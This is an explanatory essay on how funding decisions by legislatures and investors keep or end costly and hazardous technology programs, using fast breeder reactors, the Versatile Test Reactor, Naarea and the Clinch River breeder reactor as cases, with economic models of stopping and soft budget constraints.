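# Why governments keep failing dangerous technologies going and investors abandon them, and what this means for AI

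## How a technology program gets its next year of money

A large technology program takes ten years or more to build and almost never gets all its money at once. A government program depends on a series of annual budgets and a private one on a series of investments or loans, so someone has to decide repeatedly whether to continue. Programs that look alike in cost and hazard have met with very different decisions. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde, their supersonic airliner, and several governments kept paying for fast breeder reactors, long after their own advisers had recommended stopping. By contrast, American utilities abandoned many of the nuclear power stations they had ordered in the 1970s because lenders refused to provide more money, and the driverless-taxi ventures of Uber, Ford and General Motors ended when those companies stopped funding them.

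The way a technology program gets its money affects who can end it and what those people consider when they decide. It does not by itself determine whether the program ends, since governments have cancelled some very large programs and investors have carried loss-making companies for years. Private companies and the people who finance them now pay for most of the work on the most capable AI models, so anyone who hopes to stop or redirect a dangerous part of that work needs to know what makes funders stop, and whether danger is ever the reason.

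### Fast breeder reactors

A fast breeder reactor is a nuclear reactor, usually cooled by liquid sodium, that makes more plutonium fuel than it uses. Ordinary reactors split uranium-235 for energy, but it makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which they mostly leave unused. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays, and plutonium-239 splits readily. A breeder has a compact core of plutonium fuel surrounded by a blanket of uranium-238. The core contains no water, which would slow the neutrons, because plutonium releases more new neutrons when a fast one hits it. Enough neutrons are left over from the chain reaction to turn the blanket into more plutonium than the core burns. Breeders can get about 60 times as much energy from the same uranium, according to *Fast Neutron Reactors*, a survey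 by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. When the programs began, planners thought uranium was scarce and expected the number of reactors to double every decade. As late as 1984, *World status of fast reactor development*, written by Efimenko, O'Hara and Laue for the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that known uranium would run out within about 50 years. It also estimated that a breeder cost 30 to 50 percent more to build than a water-cooled reactor, and conceded that cheaper uranium and slower growth in nuclear power had delayed breeders by decades. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) points out that the shortage never came, because geologists kept finding uranium and the world had only about a tenth of the nuclear capacity by 2010 that forecasters had projected in the early 1970s.

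Sodium and plutonium are hazardous for different reasons. Sodium carries heat away very well and needs no high pressure, so it does not flash into steam when a pipe breaks, as water can in a water-cooled reactor. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and in a breeder's steam generators only thin metal separates the two. Cochran and colleagues found that sodium fires have shut down a large share of breeder reactors for long periods. Losing the coolant stops the chain reaction in an ordinary reactor but speeds it up in most breeder cores, and a collapsing core could blow itself apart in a small nuclear explosion. Whether that could break open the containment building is disputed, and the World Nuclear Association points to British and American experiments in which fast reactors shut themselves down after losing coolant flow. Plutonium is hazardous because it can be used to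 make bombs. Reusing it requires separating it from spent fuel, which removes the intense radiation that would otherwise deter a thief. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with the first plutonium it had separated for its breeder program.

Private money for breeder reactors was scarce. Efimenko and his co-authors complained in 1984 that capital markets wanted short-term returns. So governments paid instead, and those of industrialised countries reported spending about $50 billion, in 2007 dollars, on fission and breeder research combined. More recently, start-ups have tried to build small fast reactors with investors' money, so we can follow both public and private funding of closely related reactors.

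### The yearly appropriation

An appropriation is a legislature's grant of public money to a program, usually for one year. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the American procedure. Early in the year, the President sends Congress a budget request. Each department then submits a justification, which sets out what it plans to spend and how it used the previous year's money. The House and the Senate each have an appropriations committee with twelve subcommittees, one of which handles energy. The subcommittee questions officials at hearings, collects requests from other members, amends a draft bill and votes on whether to send it to the full committee. The full committee amends the bill and votes on it, and then the whole chamber does the same. The department ends up with a fixed sum for a specific purpose and may not spend more. With limited exceptions, it may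 not refuse to spend the money either, so an official who loses faith in a program midyear cannot simply shut it down.

The Versatile Test Reactor went through this procedure and lost its funding for 2022. It was to be a sodium-cooled fast reactor for testing fuels and materials at the Department of Energy's laboratory in Idaho, at a cost of between $2.6 billion and $5.8 billion. In the 2021 budget, Congress cut the project's annual funding from $65 million, according to the American Institute of Physics, and told the department to plan a partnership with private companies. The department asked for $145 million for 2022, an increase of 222 percent. The American Nuclear Society urged the House subcommittee to provide the money, warning that without such a reactor other countries would challenge America's lead in nuclear engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy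 and Water Development*, the House bill, the Senate committee's bill and the final 2022 law included no money for the project. Congress had given it roughly $110 million over its last two funded years.

The objections to the Idaho test reactor appear to have been about money rather than danger. Senate appropriators had objected that no company or foreign government had promised to contribute, according to Physics Today's *Idaho project tests the limits of DOE aid to advanced reactors* (2021). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who often criticises reactors on safety grounds, argued that taxpayers were already committed to up to $2 billion for Natrium, a commercial reactor of nearly the same design that could double as the test facility. The project's director answered that the two missions were incompatible and that test reactors are a job for government.

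Congress could stop the project without voting to cancel it, by giving it no money in the bill. Both committees had turned the project down by the summer of 2021, but design work continued into the autumn because Congress had not finished its bills and had passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds programs at the previous year's rate. Such stopgaps are common, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline*. A program's supporters in the legislature can also look for money elsewhere. The House science committee, for example, tried to get the reactor $95 million through a separate spending package that bypassed the appropriators.

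The people who vote on a program's funding have none of their own money at stake. If they stop the program, a committee member's home state may lose jobs, or the member may be blamed for letting Russia get ahead. The department loses a project and the staff who know how to run it. Taxpayers gain, but each gains so little that few will notice.

### Staged financing and loans

Private investors usually fund an unproven company in rounds, each of which they can refuse, an arrangement called staged financing. The managers bring the board a budget, and the investors pay for enough time to reach some agreed point, such as a working component, a licence or a first customer. The company then has to ask for more. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 companies and found that investors checked more often on those that spent heavily on research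 and had few physical assets. A company that has not yet built its first reactor fits that description well.

At each funding round, investors see the accounts, the test results and, perhaps most usefully, whether any outsider will buy in and at what price. They can invest, refuse, or invest on new terms, such as cheaper shares or a change of management. When a loan comes up for renewal, a lender can likewise renew it, refuse, charge more or ask for a guarantee. Because lenders don't share in the gains if the company does very well, they look mainly at whether it can repay and what they could seize if it can't. If the company fails, shareholders lose only their stakes, because they have limited liability. Lenders lose whatever the remaining assets do not cover.

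Naarea, a French company that Jean-Luc Alexandre founded in 2020, was developing a small fast reactor fuelled by molten salt. It raised €90 million in successive rounds, including €10 million of public money. It estimated that it needed about €2 billion by 2030, according to Data Center Dynamics' *French small modular reactor company Naarea looks to raise 150m*. On 3 September 2025 it went into receivership with €15 million of debt. It had been waiting for the state to promise more support, which it hoped would reassure investors, according to Génération-NT's *Naarea face à la liquidation après le retrait de son unique repreneur* (2026). The only buyer, an energy group called Eneris, withdrew on 14 January 2026, hours before a court hearing to settle the sale. Eneris said the project had reached a technological impasse, while Alexandre said Eneris did not have the money. The court held Eneris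 to its offer, and within days Eneris filed for Naarea's bankruptcy, as French Tech Journal's *Nuclear Meltdown* (2026) recounts. The two sides still disagree about whether the reactor could have worked, but no accident or safety ruling was behind their dispute.

The biggest practical difference from the Idaho reactor is that a start-up with no income becomes insolvent if nobody decides whether to fund it. When Congress was undecided, the reactor got a few more months of money at the old rate, but a start-up has to pay salaries every month and can only do so with new investment. Private funding therefore ends programs quickly, including some that deserved to continue. Investors may refuse a sound program because they cannot judge the engineering or because they are short of money that year.

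### When it pays to stop

Committees and investors face the same arithmetic. Money already spent that nobody can recover, whatever happens next, is a sunk cost. It is equally gone if the program continues and if it ends, so it is no reason for either. Two futures remain to compare. In one the funder pays what is left to pay and receives whatever the finished program is worth. In the other it stops and pays the stopping cost, meaning contract penalties, site clean-up, severance and anything else it owes for ending the program. The rule is to continue if

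value still to come − money still to be spent > − stopping cost

Suppose a funder has spent 600 on a project and must spend another 400 to finish it. The finished project will be worth 450, and stopping would add no further cost. The funder should finish, because it will gain 50 on the remaining spending. The whole project will have cost 1,000 and returned 450, a loss of 550, but stopping now would mean a loss of 600. The funder should not have started the project, but it is still right to finish it, so a government that completes a bad program is not necessarily behaving foolishly.

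Small changes in these amounts can reverse the decision. If the remaining bill is 500 instead of 400, finishing loses 50 and the funder should stop. But if stopping would cost 80, finishing is again the cheaper choice. Selling the remaining assets makes stopping more attractive, because the proceeds reduce its cost and can even turn it into a gain. When Moltex, a British developer of molten-salt reactors, ran out of funding, its administrators sold the designs and other assets for more than £6 million (Dean, 2026, *Moltex Energy, including FLEX, its small modular nuclear reactor, sold*).

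The rule depends on forecasts, which usually come from people who work on the program. If they report every year that 400 remains to be spent and that the result will be worth 450, a funder who applies the rule faithfully will pay every year and never receive the gain of 50. Managers are most tempted to underestimate costs when they expect the funder to cover any overrun, a situation economists call a soft budget constraint. Funders also differ in what they count as value. A legislator may reasonably include jobs, prestige or a secure supply of fuel, while an investor counts the money that comes back, so the same program can pass one test and fail the other without either funder making a mistake.

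Suppose finishing the program also imposes an expected cost of 100 on outsiders, such as people living downwind of a sodium fire.

| Who is counting | Finish | Stop now | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder, from today | 450 − 400 = 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The funder, over the whole project | 450 − 1,000 = −550 | −600 | 50 |
| Society, from today | 450 − 400 − 100 = −50 | 0 | −50 |

The funder, whether a ministry or a bank, still gains 50 by going on, while society as a whole loses 50. It won't stop because of the danger unless something makes it count the harm, such as a court that awards damages, a regulator that demands expensive protection, or voters who will punish a minister for an accident. In this example, the funder has to bear more than half of the harm before stopping becomes its better choice. Governments sometimes count the harm unprompted, since the people at risk are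 often their own citizens. But the harm may also fall abroad or on a later generation, as it would if somebody stole plutonium and used it decades afterwards, and budget requests don't include that kind of harm.

### Failing and dangerous

A program is failing if it cannot give its funder enough to justify the remaining spending, and dangerous if it exposes people outside it to serious harm. Accounts of cancelled projects often confuse the two, which makes a project that went bankrupt look like one that was stopped because it was dangerous.

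Naarea was failing but not dangerous. It had no reactor that could leak or burn, and it ended because nobody would pay for the next stage. The US Department of Energy's synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays for visiting scientists, are neither failing nor dangerous. They earn little, but they do the work the department funds and pose no serious threat to people nearby.

Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor, at Dounreay in Scotland, ran from 1974 to 1994 with sodium leaks and long shutdowns. Its hazards had been present throughout those twenty years, and it closed when the government withdrew the funding.

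Russia's BN-600 breeder reactor shows that markets and budgets can't be relied on to stop a dangerous technology. Between 1980 and 1997 it had 27 sodium leaks, 14 of which led to fires. Its designers had put the steam generators in separate bunkers and added a spare, so the reactor could keep running during repairs. Efimenko and colleagues reported that in 1983 it produced 72 percent of its possible output, a good figure for any reactor of the time. Cochran and colleagues, who are critics of breeders, attributed this record to its operators' willingness to keep running it despite the fires. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote their chapter on Russia, did not share the group's pessimism about the technology. The plant has delivered what its funder wanted and has supplied electricity since 1980.

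## Why governments find programs hard to end

The BN-600 produced electricity, so Russia had an obvious reason to keep it running. But governments have also kept paying for programs that produced very little. This can happen even when every legislator, official and funder involved makes a choice that is sensible for them, though critics tend to call the continued funding irrational.

### Local benefits and national taxes

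Each member of the US House of Representatives answers to the voters of one district, while taxpayers everywhere pay for what the House votes to build. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, worked out what this does to the size of public projects. Suppose that one district gets all the benefit of a project and n districts share the cost equally. The country does best if the project grows until one more dollar of spending brings exactly one more dollar of benefit. The district compares that benefit with only its own share of the dollar. If b′ is the extra benefit from making the project slightly larger and c′ is the extra cost, the preferred size is the one at which

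for the country: b′ = c′

for the district: b′ = c′ ÷ n

Extra benefits usually shrink as a project grows, so the district wants a larger project than the country should build.

The House has 435 districts. Suppose the first dollar spent on a laboratory brings its district $1.50 in benefits, and each further million dollars of spending lowers that return by one cent. The country should stop at $50 million, when another dollar brings back just a dollar and the total gain is $12.5 million. But the district pays only 1/435 of each dollar, or about a quarter of a cent, so it wants to continue until another dollar brings back less than that, which happens just short of $150 million. By then the laboratory has cost nearly $150 million and produced $112.5 million in benefits for the district, so the country has lost about $37 million. The district's share of the cost is about $344,000 in taxes.

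If every district gets a laboratory like this, each one loses, because it pays nearly $150 million in taxes for $112.5 million in benefits. But a district that gave up its own laboratory would save only $344,000 in taxes and would still pay for the other 434.

Weingast and his co-authors also argued that legislators count local wages and contracts as benefits. These are costs to the country, since an engineer who is building a reactor is not building something else. But as a project gets more expensive, it can become more attractive to a legislator whose district supplies the engineers.

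A project that helps one district and costs the other 434 money should lose a majority vote, so the theory has to explain how such projects win one. Members can trade votes, supporting each other's projects. A program's managers can also place subcontracts in many districts. And taxpayers have too little at stake to campaign against the workers at the site, since another $435 million for a half-built reactor costs each resident little more than a dollar. A program should therefore be hardest to end once construction has started and its contractors are working in many states. Congress stopped funding the Versatile Test Reactor while it was still a design and had no construction workforce to defend it.

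Only some dangers follow the same pattern. A sodium fire would mostly harm people near the reactor, so the district that gets the jobs also bears most of the risk, and its voters can weigh the jobs against it. Stolen plutonium could harm people anywhere, so no single district has enough at stake to campaign against that risk.

### A funder nobody expects to refuse

In the socialist economies of Eastern Europe, firms that lost money rarely went bankrupt because the state covered their losses. Firms came to expect these rescues and stopped worrying about profit, a pattern the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. Most explanations of why the state rescued firms were political, such as a wish to avoid unemployment. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) proposed an economic explanation that would apply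 even to a funder who cared only about profit.

In their model, a manager asks a bank to fund a project. The manager knows whether the project is sound, but the bank finds out only after paying the first instalment. Suppose the instalment is 100. A sound project needs nothing more and returns 120. An unsound one needs another 100 and returns 130 in all. A bank that knew this from the start would turn the unsound project down, because it costs 200 and loses 70. But once the bank has spent the first 100, finishing the project costs another 100 and returns 130, which leaves the bank 30 better off than stopping. So the bank pays, and managers with unsound projects know in advance that it will. They would rather not start a project that the bank will stop halfway, but they gain salary and reputation from one they finish, so they apply.

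The bank may still make money overall. If nine projects in ten are sound, it gains 20 on each of those and loses 70 on the tenth, for a total of 110. It would make 180 if nobody had proposed the unsound project. It could try to deter such proposals by announcing that it never pays a second instalment, but nobody would believe this, because carrying out the threat would cost it 30. The bank applies the stopping rule correctly, and it loses money because managers can predict that it will do so. It is not trying to rescue the lost 100, which is the mistake psychologists have studied in experiments on sunk costs.

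Now suppose the first bank had only 100 to lend, so it needs a second lender to finish the unsound project. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the project's return depends on how closely the first lender supervises it, which the second lender cannot see. Suppose also that the finished project will be worth either 325 or nothing, and that the cost of supervision rises with the square of the chance of success it produces. A single bank that owned the whole project would do best to spend 130 on supervision for an 80 percent chance of success. The project's expected value would then be 260, or 130 after paying for supervision, which is the return in the example above.

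A second lender who believed in the 80 percent chance would want 125 of the 325 in exchange for its 100. That would leave the first lender with only 200 from a success, so it would supervise less, and the chance of success would drop to about 49 percent. A second lender who foresaw this would ask for 203. The first lender would then keep 122 and supervise even less, lowering the chance to 30 percent. At 30 percent the second lender would need 333, more than the project can ever be worth, so the lenders can't agree on terms and the project ends. Managers with unsound projects can foresee this too, so they don't apply. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention a simpler obstacle, which is that refinancing becomes harder to arrange as more lenders have to agree to it.

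The model implies that how much money a funder has available matters more than whether the funder is public or private. The two economists describe the central authority in a planned economy as too liquid, because it can print money to refinance projects. A private company with a large cash reserve would find it just as hard to refuse refinancing. A big lender that had already committed all its money would behave much like a small one, unless its other investments paid off in time. A ministry with a fixed budget and no prospect of extra money might refuse quite easily.

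Public ownership can still make some difference. A government may count both its own return and what the people running the project gain. If investing another 100 would return only 90 to the funder but be worth 20 to the people running the project, a bank would stop funding it, while such a government would continue.

Small lenders, however, can discourage slow but valuable projects. Dewatripont and Maskin added to their model a project that takes two instalments but returns more than the 200 it costs, without supervision. When lenders are small, capable managers cannot count on the second instalment, so they choose quick projects with modest returns. When lenders are large, the same managers choose the slow, valuable projects, and the profits can more than cover the losses on unsound ones. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied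 more on long relationships with banks, seemed more patient than British and American ones. So a hard budget constraint, the expectation that nobody will pay again after an overrun, can prevent good reactors from being built as well as bad ones. Dewatripont and Maskin call their model highly stylised, and the paper contains no statistical test of these claims.

### Agencies, contractors and ministers

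A government that wants to end a program may have to deal with a ministry, a trade union and several hundred suppliers, while the bank in that model has to deal only with a manager who wants money. Eugene Bardach argued in *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976) that ending a policy is unusually harsh politics because the people who will lose know who they are and fight hard. Politicians also dislike admitting mistakes, and they get more credit for starting programs than for ending them.

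*A theory of termination in the policy process* (DeLeon, 1977) gives six reasons why government organisations and policies last so long. People find it unpleasant to think about ending things. Founders design organisations to be permanent. Organisations that have finished or failed at one task find another. Those who benefit from a program, inside and outside the government, form coalitions to defend it. Laws and procedures protect staff and clients. A replacement is expensive to set up, so officials prefer to repair what they have.

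Several of these reasons are especially strong for a large technology program. The minister usually has to rely on forecasts from the program's own engineers, who would lose their jobs if it ended. Contractors can tell each legislator how many jobs their district would lose. The minister may also have announced the program in person and promised that it would work. Putting more money into a failing project because of one's own earlier part in it is called escalation of commitment. A successor from another party doesn't have this reason to continue, and may be glad to cancel a rival's favourite project. If ministers' personal reputations do much to keep programs going, programs should end more often after a change of government.

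DeLeon's main remedy was to give agencies a reason to evaluate their own programs and close the poor ones. One way would be to let an agency keep the savings. In *Obstacles to the Termination of Air Force Activities*, Hill, Glennan and Bodilly (1986) made a related suggestion, that the US Air Force might keep more control over its missions by choosing what to end. They reviewed research on barriers to ending activities in private firms and government agencies, and looked at large companies that had closed or sold major businesses. Company managers, like those in a ministry, may defend an activity they have built up.

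Governments do end programs despite this resistance, but usually not because an evaluation found that a program performed poorly. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, named three reasons for ending programs: to save money, to remove something inefficient, and to serve a political ideology. He thought ideology appeared to be the most important. He did not list danger separately, but a safety objection could still lead a government to end a program for any of these reasons, for example if new safety equipment made a reactor too expensive or if an antinuclear party joined the government.

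### How often government agencies end

The best-known evidence that governments rarely close organisations comes from *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976). Of the 175 organisations inside the main US executive departments in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. Kaufman also found that American businesses failed at about twice the rate at which these organisations closed.

Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's method misses every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Such an agency would appear on neither of Kaufman's lists. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close. Lewis instead used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory that lists abolished agencies, to follow the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, with some exclusions. He found that 251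 of 426 had ended. His article gives this as 62 percent, but the correct figure is 59 percent, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies followed | 175 that existed in 1923 | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 |
| Ended by the last year | 27 (15 percent) | 251 (59 percent) |
| Rough yearly rate of ending | 0.3 percent | 4 percent |

Lewis then estimated what raised or lowered a surviving agency's chance of ending in a given year. The risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when control was divided. It more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control came under the other party's full control. These results fit deLeon's view of ideology and the idea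 that programs depend on the people who started them. Agencies that Congress had created by law were only about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which suggests that the need for a vote does protect them. But the size of an agency's budget made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that large spending protects an organisation by itself.

A shortage of public money seems to protect agencies from closure. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that federal agencies from the same period were least likely to end when deficits were high. They argued that politicians who are short of money put off closures because closing an agency is itself expensive. A tight budget makes the next instalment harder to pay, so Dewatripont and Maskin's work alone might suggest that a government with less cash would find it easier to refuse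 further funding. But a tight budget also makes it harder to pay for severance and clean-up this year, even if closing would save money over ten years.

Private organisations may not die much faster than public ones, either. Glor (2013) found 33 studies of how often organisations die, 21 of which passed her two tests for reliability and comparability. The US federal government had the highest average death rate, though she had expected the private sector to. This makes it hard to argue that government organisations are nearly immortal.

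But agency deaths are a poor measure of how often governments stop projects. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it changed its name, location and functions, even if its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to take over the commission's remaining duties. Lewis also excluded research institutions and programs too small for the government's directory, so his data omit many technology projects. A project can also outlive its agency or end before it. The American breeder program's Clinch River reactor project survived both the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and the folding of one of its successors into the new Department of Energy in 1977. The Versatile Test Reactor lost its funding while the Department of Energy carried on.

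*Public policy termination*, another of deLeon's papers, distinguishes ending a government function from ending an organisation. In their study of parliamentary systems, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) likewise distinguish ending a policy from ending an agency. A government may keep doing nuclear research indefinitely while reorganising the responsible agency every decade and cancelling individual reactors. Kaufman's and Lewis's figures apply only to agencies.

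### Six American technology programs

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six programs through which the US government tried to develop technology for commercial use: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuels from coal, and solar cells. For each program, they compared the expected economic benefits with the results and examined the politics that kept it funded.

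Cohen and Noll judged only the satellite program a clear success. The solar-cell program made good progress until the Reagan administration cut it heavily. The other four failed economically, and Congress kept funding them after the case for them had weakened. Cohen and Noll argued that a program gains political support when it moves from research to building something large, because construction brings big contracts to particular places. This tempts managers to build before the research is ready and makes legislators reluctant to stop when the results are bad. Weingast and his co-authors would predict something similar. But a program with few contractors to defend it can lose much of its funding even when it is doing well, as the solar-cell program did.

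Six programs are too few to give a failure rate, and Cohen and Noll did not compare them with a matching group of private projects, so their book cannot show that governments are worse than investors at stopping projects. They also measured economic value, which reveals little about whether danger influenced the decisions. But their cases show that governments do sometimes stop. Congress ended the supersonic airliner in 1971 and, after years of repeated votes, Clinch River in 1983. In 1985 it ended the corporation it had set up to finance synthetic fuels. Of the four failures, only the shuttle went into regular service.

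## Yearly votes in Congress: the Clinch River breeder reactor

The Clinch River breeder reactor needed new money from Congress every year for thirteen years, and for almost four of those years the president tried to end it. It was to be a sodium-cooled reactor of about 380 megawatts, roughly a third the size of a commercial plant, near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The site was cleared and a large stock of components was finished, but the reactor was never built.

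### An estimate that grew tenfold

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, wanted to show that a breeder could get a licence and supply a power company reliably. In 1970 Congress authorised it to build one with private industry. The commission shared the general fear of a uranium shortage and expected the country to have 1,000 reactors by 2000. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) puts the actual number at 103.

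Henry Sokolski worked for the senator who led the conservative campaign against the reactor, so he is well informed but not neutral. He recounts the meeting that approved the funding as David Freeman, an adviser to President Nixon, remembered it. Nixon asked the commission's chairman whether the reactor would be another supersonic airliner, a project that Congress was about to reject as uneconomic. The chairman assured him it would not, and Nixon said he would go ahead anyway. Freeman believed that Nixon doubted the reactor would ever pay but wanted a flagship project.

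In 1971 the commission expected the reactor to cost $400 million, and the electric utilities promised $257 million of that. A year later the estimate had risen to nearly $700 million, but the utilities' promise had not changed, according to *The Clinch River Folly* (England, 1982), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. From then on, taxpayers had to pay for every overrun. The last column below shows how much of each new estimate the utilities' promise would have covered.

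| Year of estimate | Cost to design and build | Expected start | Utilities' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $0.4 billion | – | 64% |
| 1972 | $0.7 billion | 1980 | 37% |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | 1982 | 15% |
| 1976 | $1.9 billion | 1983 | 14% |
| 1979 | $2.6 billion | 1987 | 10% |
| 1981 | $3.2 billion | 1990 | 8% |
| 1983 | about $4 billion | about 1990 | 6% |

The figures for 1974 to 1979 come from *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO treated $700 million as the original price and did not mention the earlier $400 million. The 1981 total is from GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981). In 1983 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the project, still gave a total of $3.6 billion. But according to documents in the Congressional Record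 (1983), it had already spent about $1.6 billion and said it needed another $2.5 billion, which adds up to about $4 billion.

Critics quoted much higher figures because they counted more costs. In 1982 GAO put the cost of building and running the reactor at more than $8.8 billion, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982), an environmental group's guide to the vote. Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) explained that GAO's new estimate included $3.9 billion of interest on money the government would have to borrow. England arrived at $8 billion to $11 billion by also adding plutonium fuel, a fuel factory, part of a reprocessing plant and the cost of likely delays. Private utilities count interest when they price a power station, so leaving it out made Clinch River look cheap beside a commercial plant. Critics who said the utilities were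 paying less than 3 percent were comparing the utilities' promised contribution with the $8.8 billion.

By late 1982 the utilities had contributed only $122 million, half of it in kind. An industry executive told England that the utilities supported the reactor because it cost them virtually nothing and tested how far the government would go to support nuclear power.

### Carter's attempt to stop it

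On 7 April 1977 President Carter proposed putting off commercial breeders and ending the Clinch River project in Tennessee. He feared that if other countries adopted plutonium fuel, more of them would acquire nuclear weapons. His officials also expected slower growth in electricity use and more plentiful uranium, and concluded that the country would not need commercial breeders until about 2025. They considered Clinch River too small, too expensive and technically out of date. They proposed instead a design study for a plant of 650 to 900 megawatts, with no commitment to build it.

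Congress kept appropriating money. Carter vetoed an authorisation bill for the Department of Energy, mainly because it included the reactor, but he still could not refuse to spend what Congress had granted. In early 1978, GAO's *Review of the Present Status of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* found that he was not withholding funds. But his officials ran the project, and they suspended licensing work and blocked site preparation while they kept paying manufacturers to design the plant and make its parts. This cost about $15 million a month. In *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, Carter called it "a shameful waste" that he was compelled to continue.

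So Congress could keep funding the reactor but couldn't make the administration build it. GAO attributed $410 million of the increase in the estimated cost up to 1979 to this stalemate, and more than $700 million to inflation. Supporters could say, with some justification, that their opponents had caused part of the overrun they complained about.

The stalemate also changed what it would cost to stop.

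| | 1979 | 1981 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already spent | $0.67 billion | about $1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Still to spend if finished | $1.64 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Cost of stopping | $151–350 million | $248–422 million | at least $175 million |
| Extra cost of finishing | $1.3–1.5 billion | $1.8–2.0 billion | up to $2.3 billion |

After two more years of contracts and components, GAO's lower estimate of the cost of stopping the project had risen by almost $100 million and its upper estimate by $72 million. American prices rose by about a quarter in that time, which accounts for all of the increase in the upper estimate but only part of the increase in the lower one. The top of the earlier range had allowed for lawsuits, but the later range left out any damages the utilities might win in court. The 1983 figure, from The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*,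 is only the bottom of a range, so it is not evidence that stopping had become cheaper.

Between 1979 and 1981, the cost of finishing rose more than the cost of stopping. The 1979 figure for remaining spending covers only the government's share, but even if the utilities had paid everything they still owed, the government's cost to finish rose by more than $300 million. If sunk costs are ignored, the reactor had to be worth at least $1.3 billion to justify finishing it in 1979 and about $1.8 billion in 1981. Every year of funding without construction made finishing harder to defend. Yet GAO listed the possible waste of the first $674 million, a sunk cost, among its reasons for continuing.

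### The case for building it

GAO had better arguments than that one. It asked whether a country that wanted a strong breeder program, as both Carter and Congress said they did, should build this plant. It concluded yes, mainly because nobody could forecast electricity demand or uranium supplies 45 years ahead. The Department of Energy thought the country probably had 4.4 million tons of uranium, while the National Academy of Sciences advised planning on 1.8 million. If the lower figure was right, the country might need breeders decades earlier than Carter expected, and a demonstration plant would be insurance against that.

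Engineers told GAO that nothing could replace testing components in a working reactor, and that the most reliable way to develop them was in steps of increasing size. They thought going straight to a larger plant would be safe, but expected more breakdowns and higher costs. Utilities regarded getting a licence as the hardest part, and the larger plant the government proposed might never have gone through licensing. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, GAO thought that avoiding a public licensing process would damage confidence in breeders. Manufacturers warned that they might lay off or reassign up to 70 percent of the people on the project, and that rebuilding the industry could take 10 to 20 years.

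GAO also rejected Carter's claim that the reactor was obsolete. It asked the officials responsible for nuclear energy to support the claim, and they could not. It also did not accept that cancelling the reactor would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because other countries were continuing with their own breeders and the United States would have less influence over them.

The department replied that uncertainty alone was no reason to build. It said an early breeder would pay only if the number of ordinary reactors grew fast, efforts to make them use less uranium failed, breeders turned out cheap to build and uranium ran short. It accused GAO of never asking how likely that combination was. The department had the stronger argument here, and later price estimates soon supported it. By 1982, Science reported, studies had found that breeders would break even at a uranium price of $120 to $280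 a pound in 1980 dollars, while the department expected a price of only $48 in 1995. Protection against a shortage was still worth something, but the country could get much of that protection for less money by continuing breeder research without the Tennessee plant. By 1981 GAO itself recommended a demonstration breeder that was "not necessarily Clinch River", and it told Congress to consider ending the whole program if members couldn't agree on one.

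### Reagan, Baker and a majority of one

Ronald Reagan revived the project when he took office in 1981. His administration backed spending $254 million on it in 1982, although he was cutting other programs. In May 1981 the House Science and Technology Committee voted 22 to 18 against the money. Conservatives in the House called the reactor a costly boondoggle, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* (1981). But the committee did not control appropriations. Later that year the Senate voted 48 to 46 to block an amendment that would have halved the reactor's funding, as recorded in the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981).

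Bulldozers began clearing the site on 22 September 1982, after an appeals court lifted an order that environmental lawyers had won. That month, a Senate attempt to end the funding failed by one vote. In December the House took the money out of a stopgap spending bill, and on 16 December the Senate put it back by 49 votes to 48. Negotiators for the two chambers then agreed to pay for engineering and site preparation but not construction. They also told the department to look for private money.

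The reactor's most important defender was Howard Baker, the Republican leader of the Senate, who represented Tennessee. Sokolski, an opponent, writes that a majority of House members had received public works for their districts in exchange for their support, and that others feared losing theirs. A newspaper report in the Congressional Record describes one such negotiation. The department had offered to reserve $100 million of work for minority-owned contractors, hoping to win votes from black members of the House, and Representative Mervyn Dymally was holding out for $150 million. Theories of distributive politics predict this kind of bargain.

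Baker's backing also lost the project some supporters. Heritage had promoted it until 1981, when Sokolski went to work there. Sokolski recalls asking the research director, who disliked Baker, why the foundation was supporting an enormous public-works project in Baker's home state. He says the director hadn't known where the project was, and commissioned an attack on it within two days. In 1982, when Science asked about stories that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for supporting a tax increase, Sokolski played down that motive and said the real objection was waste.

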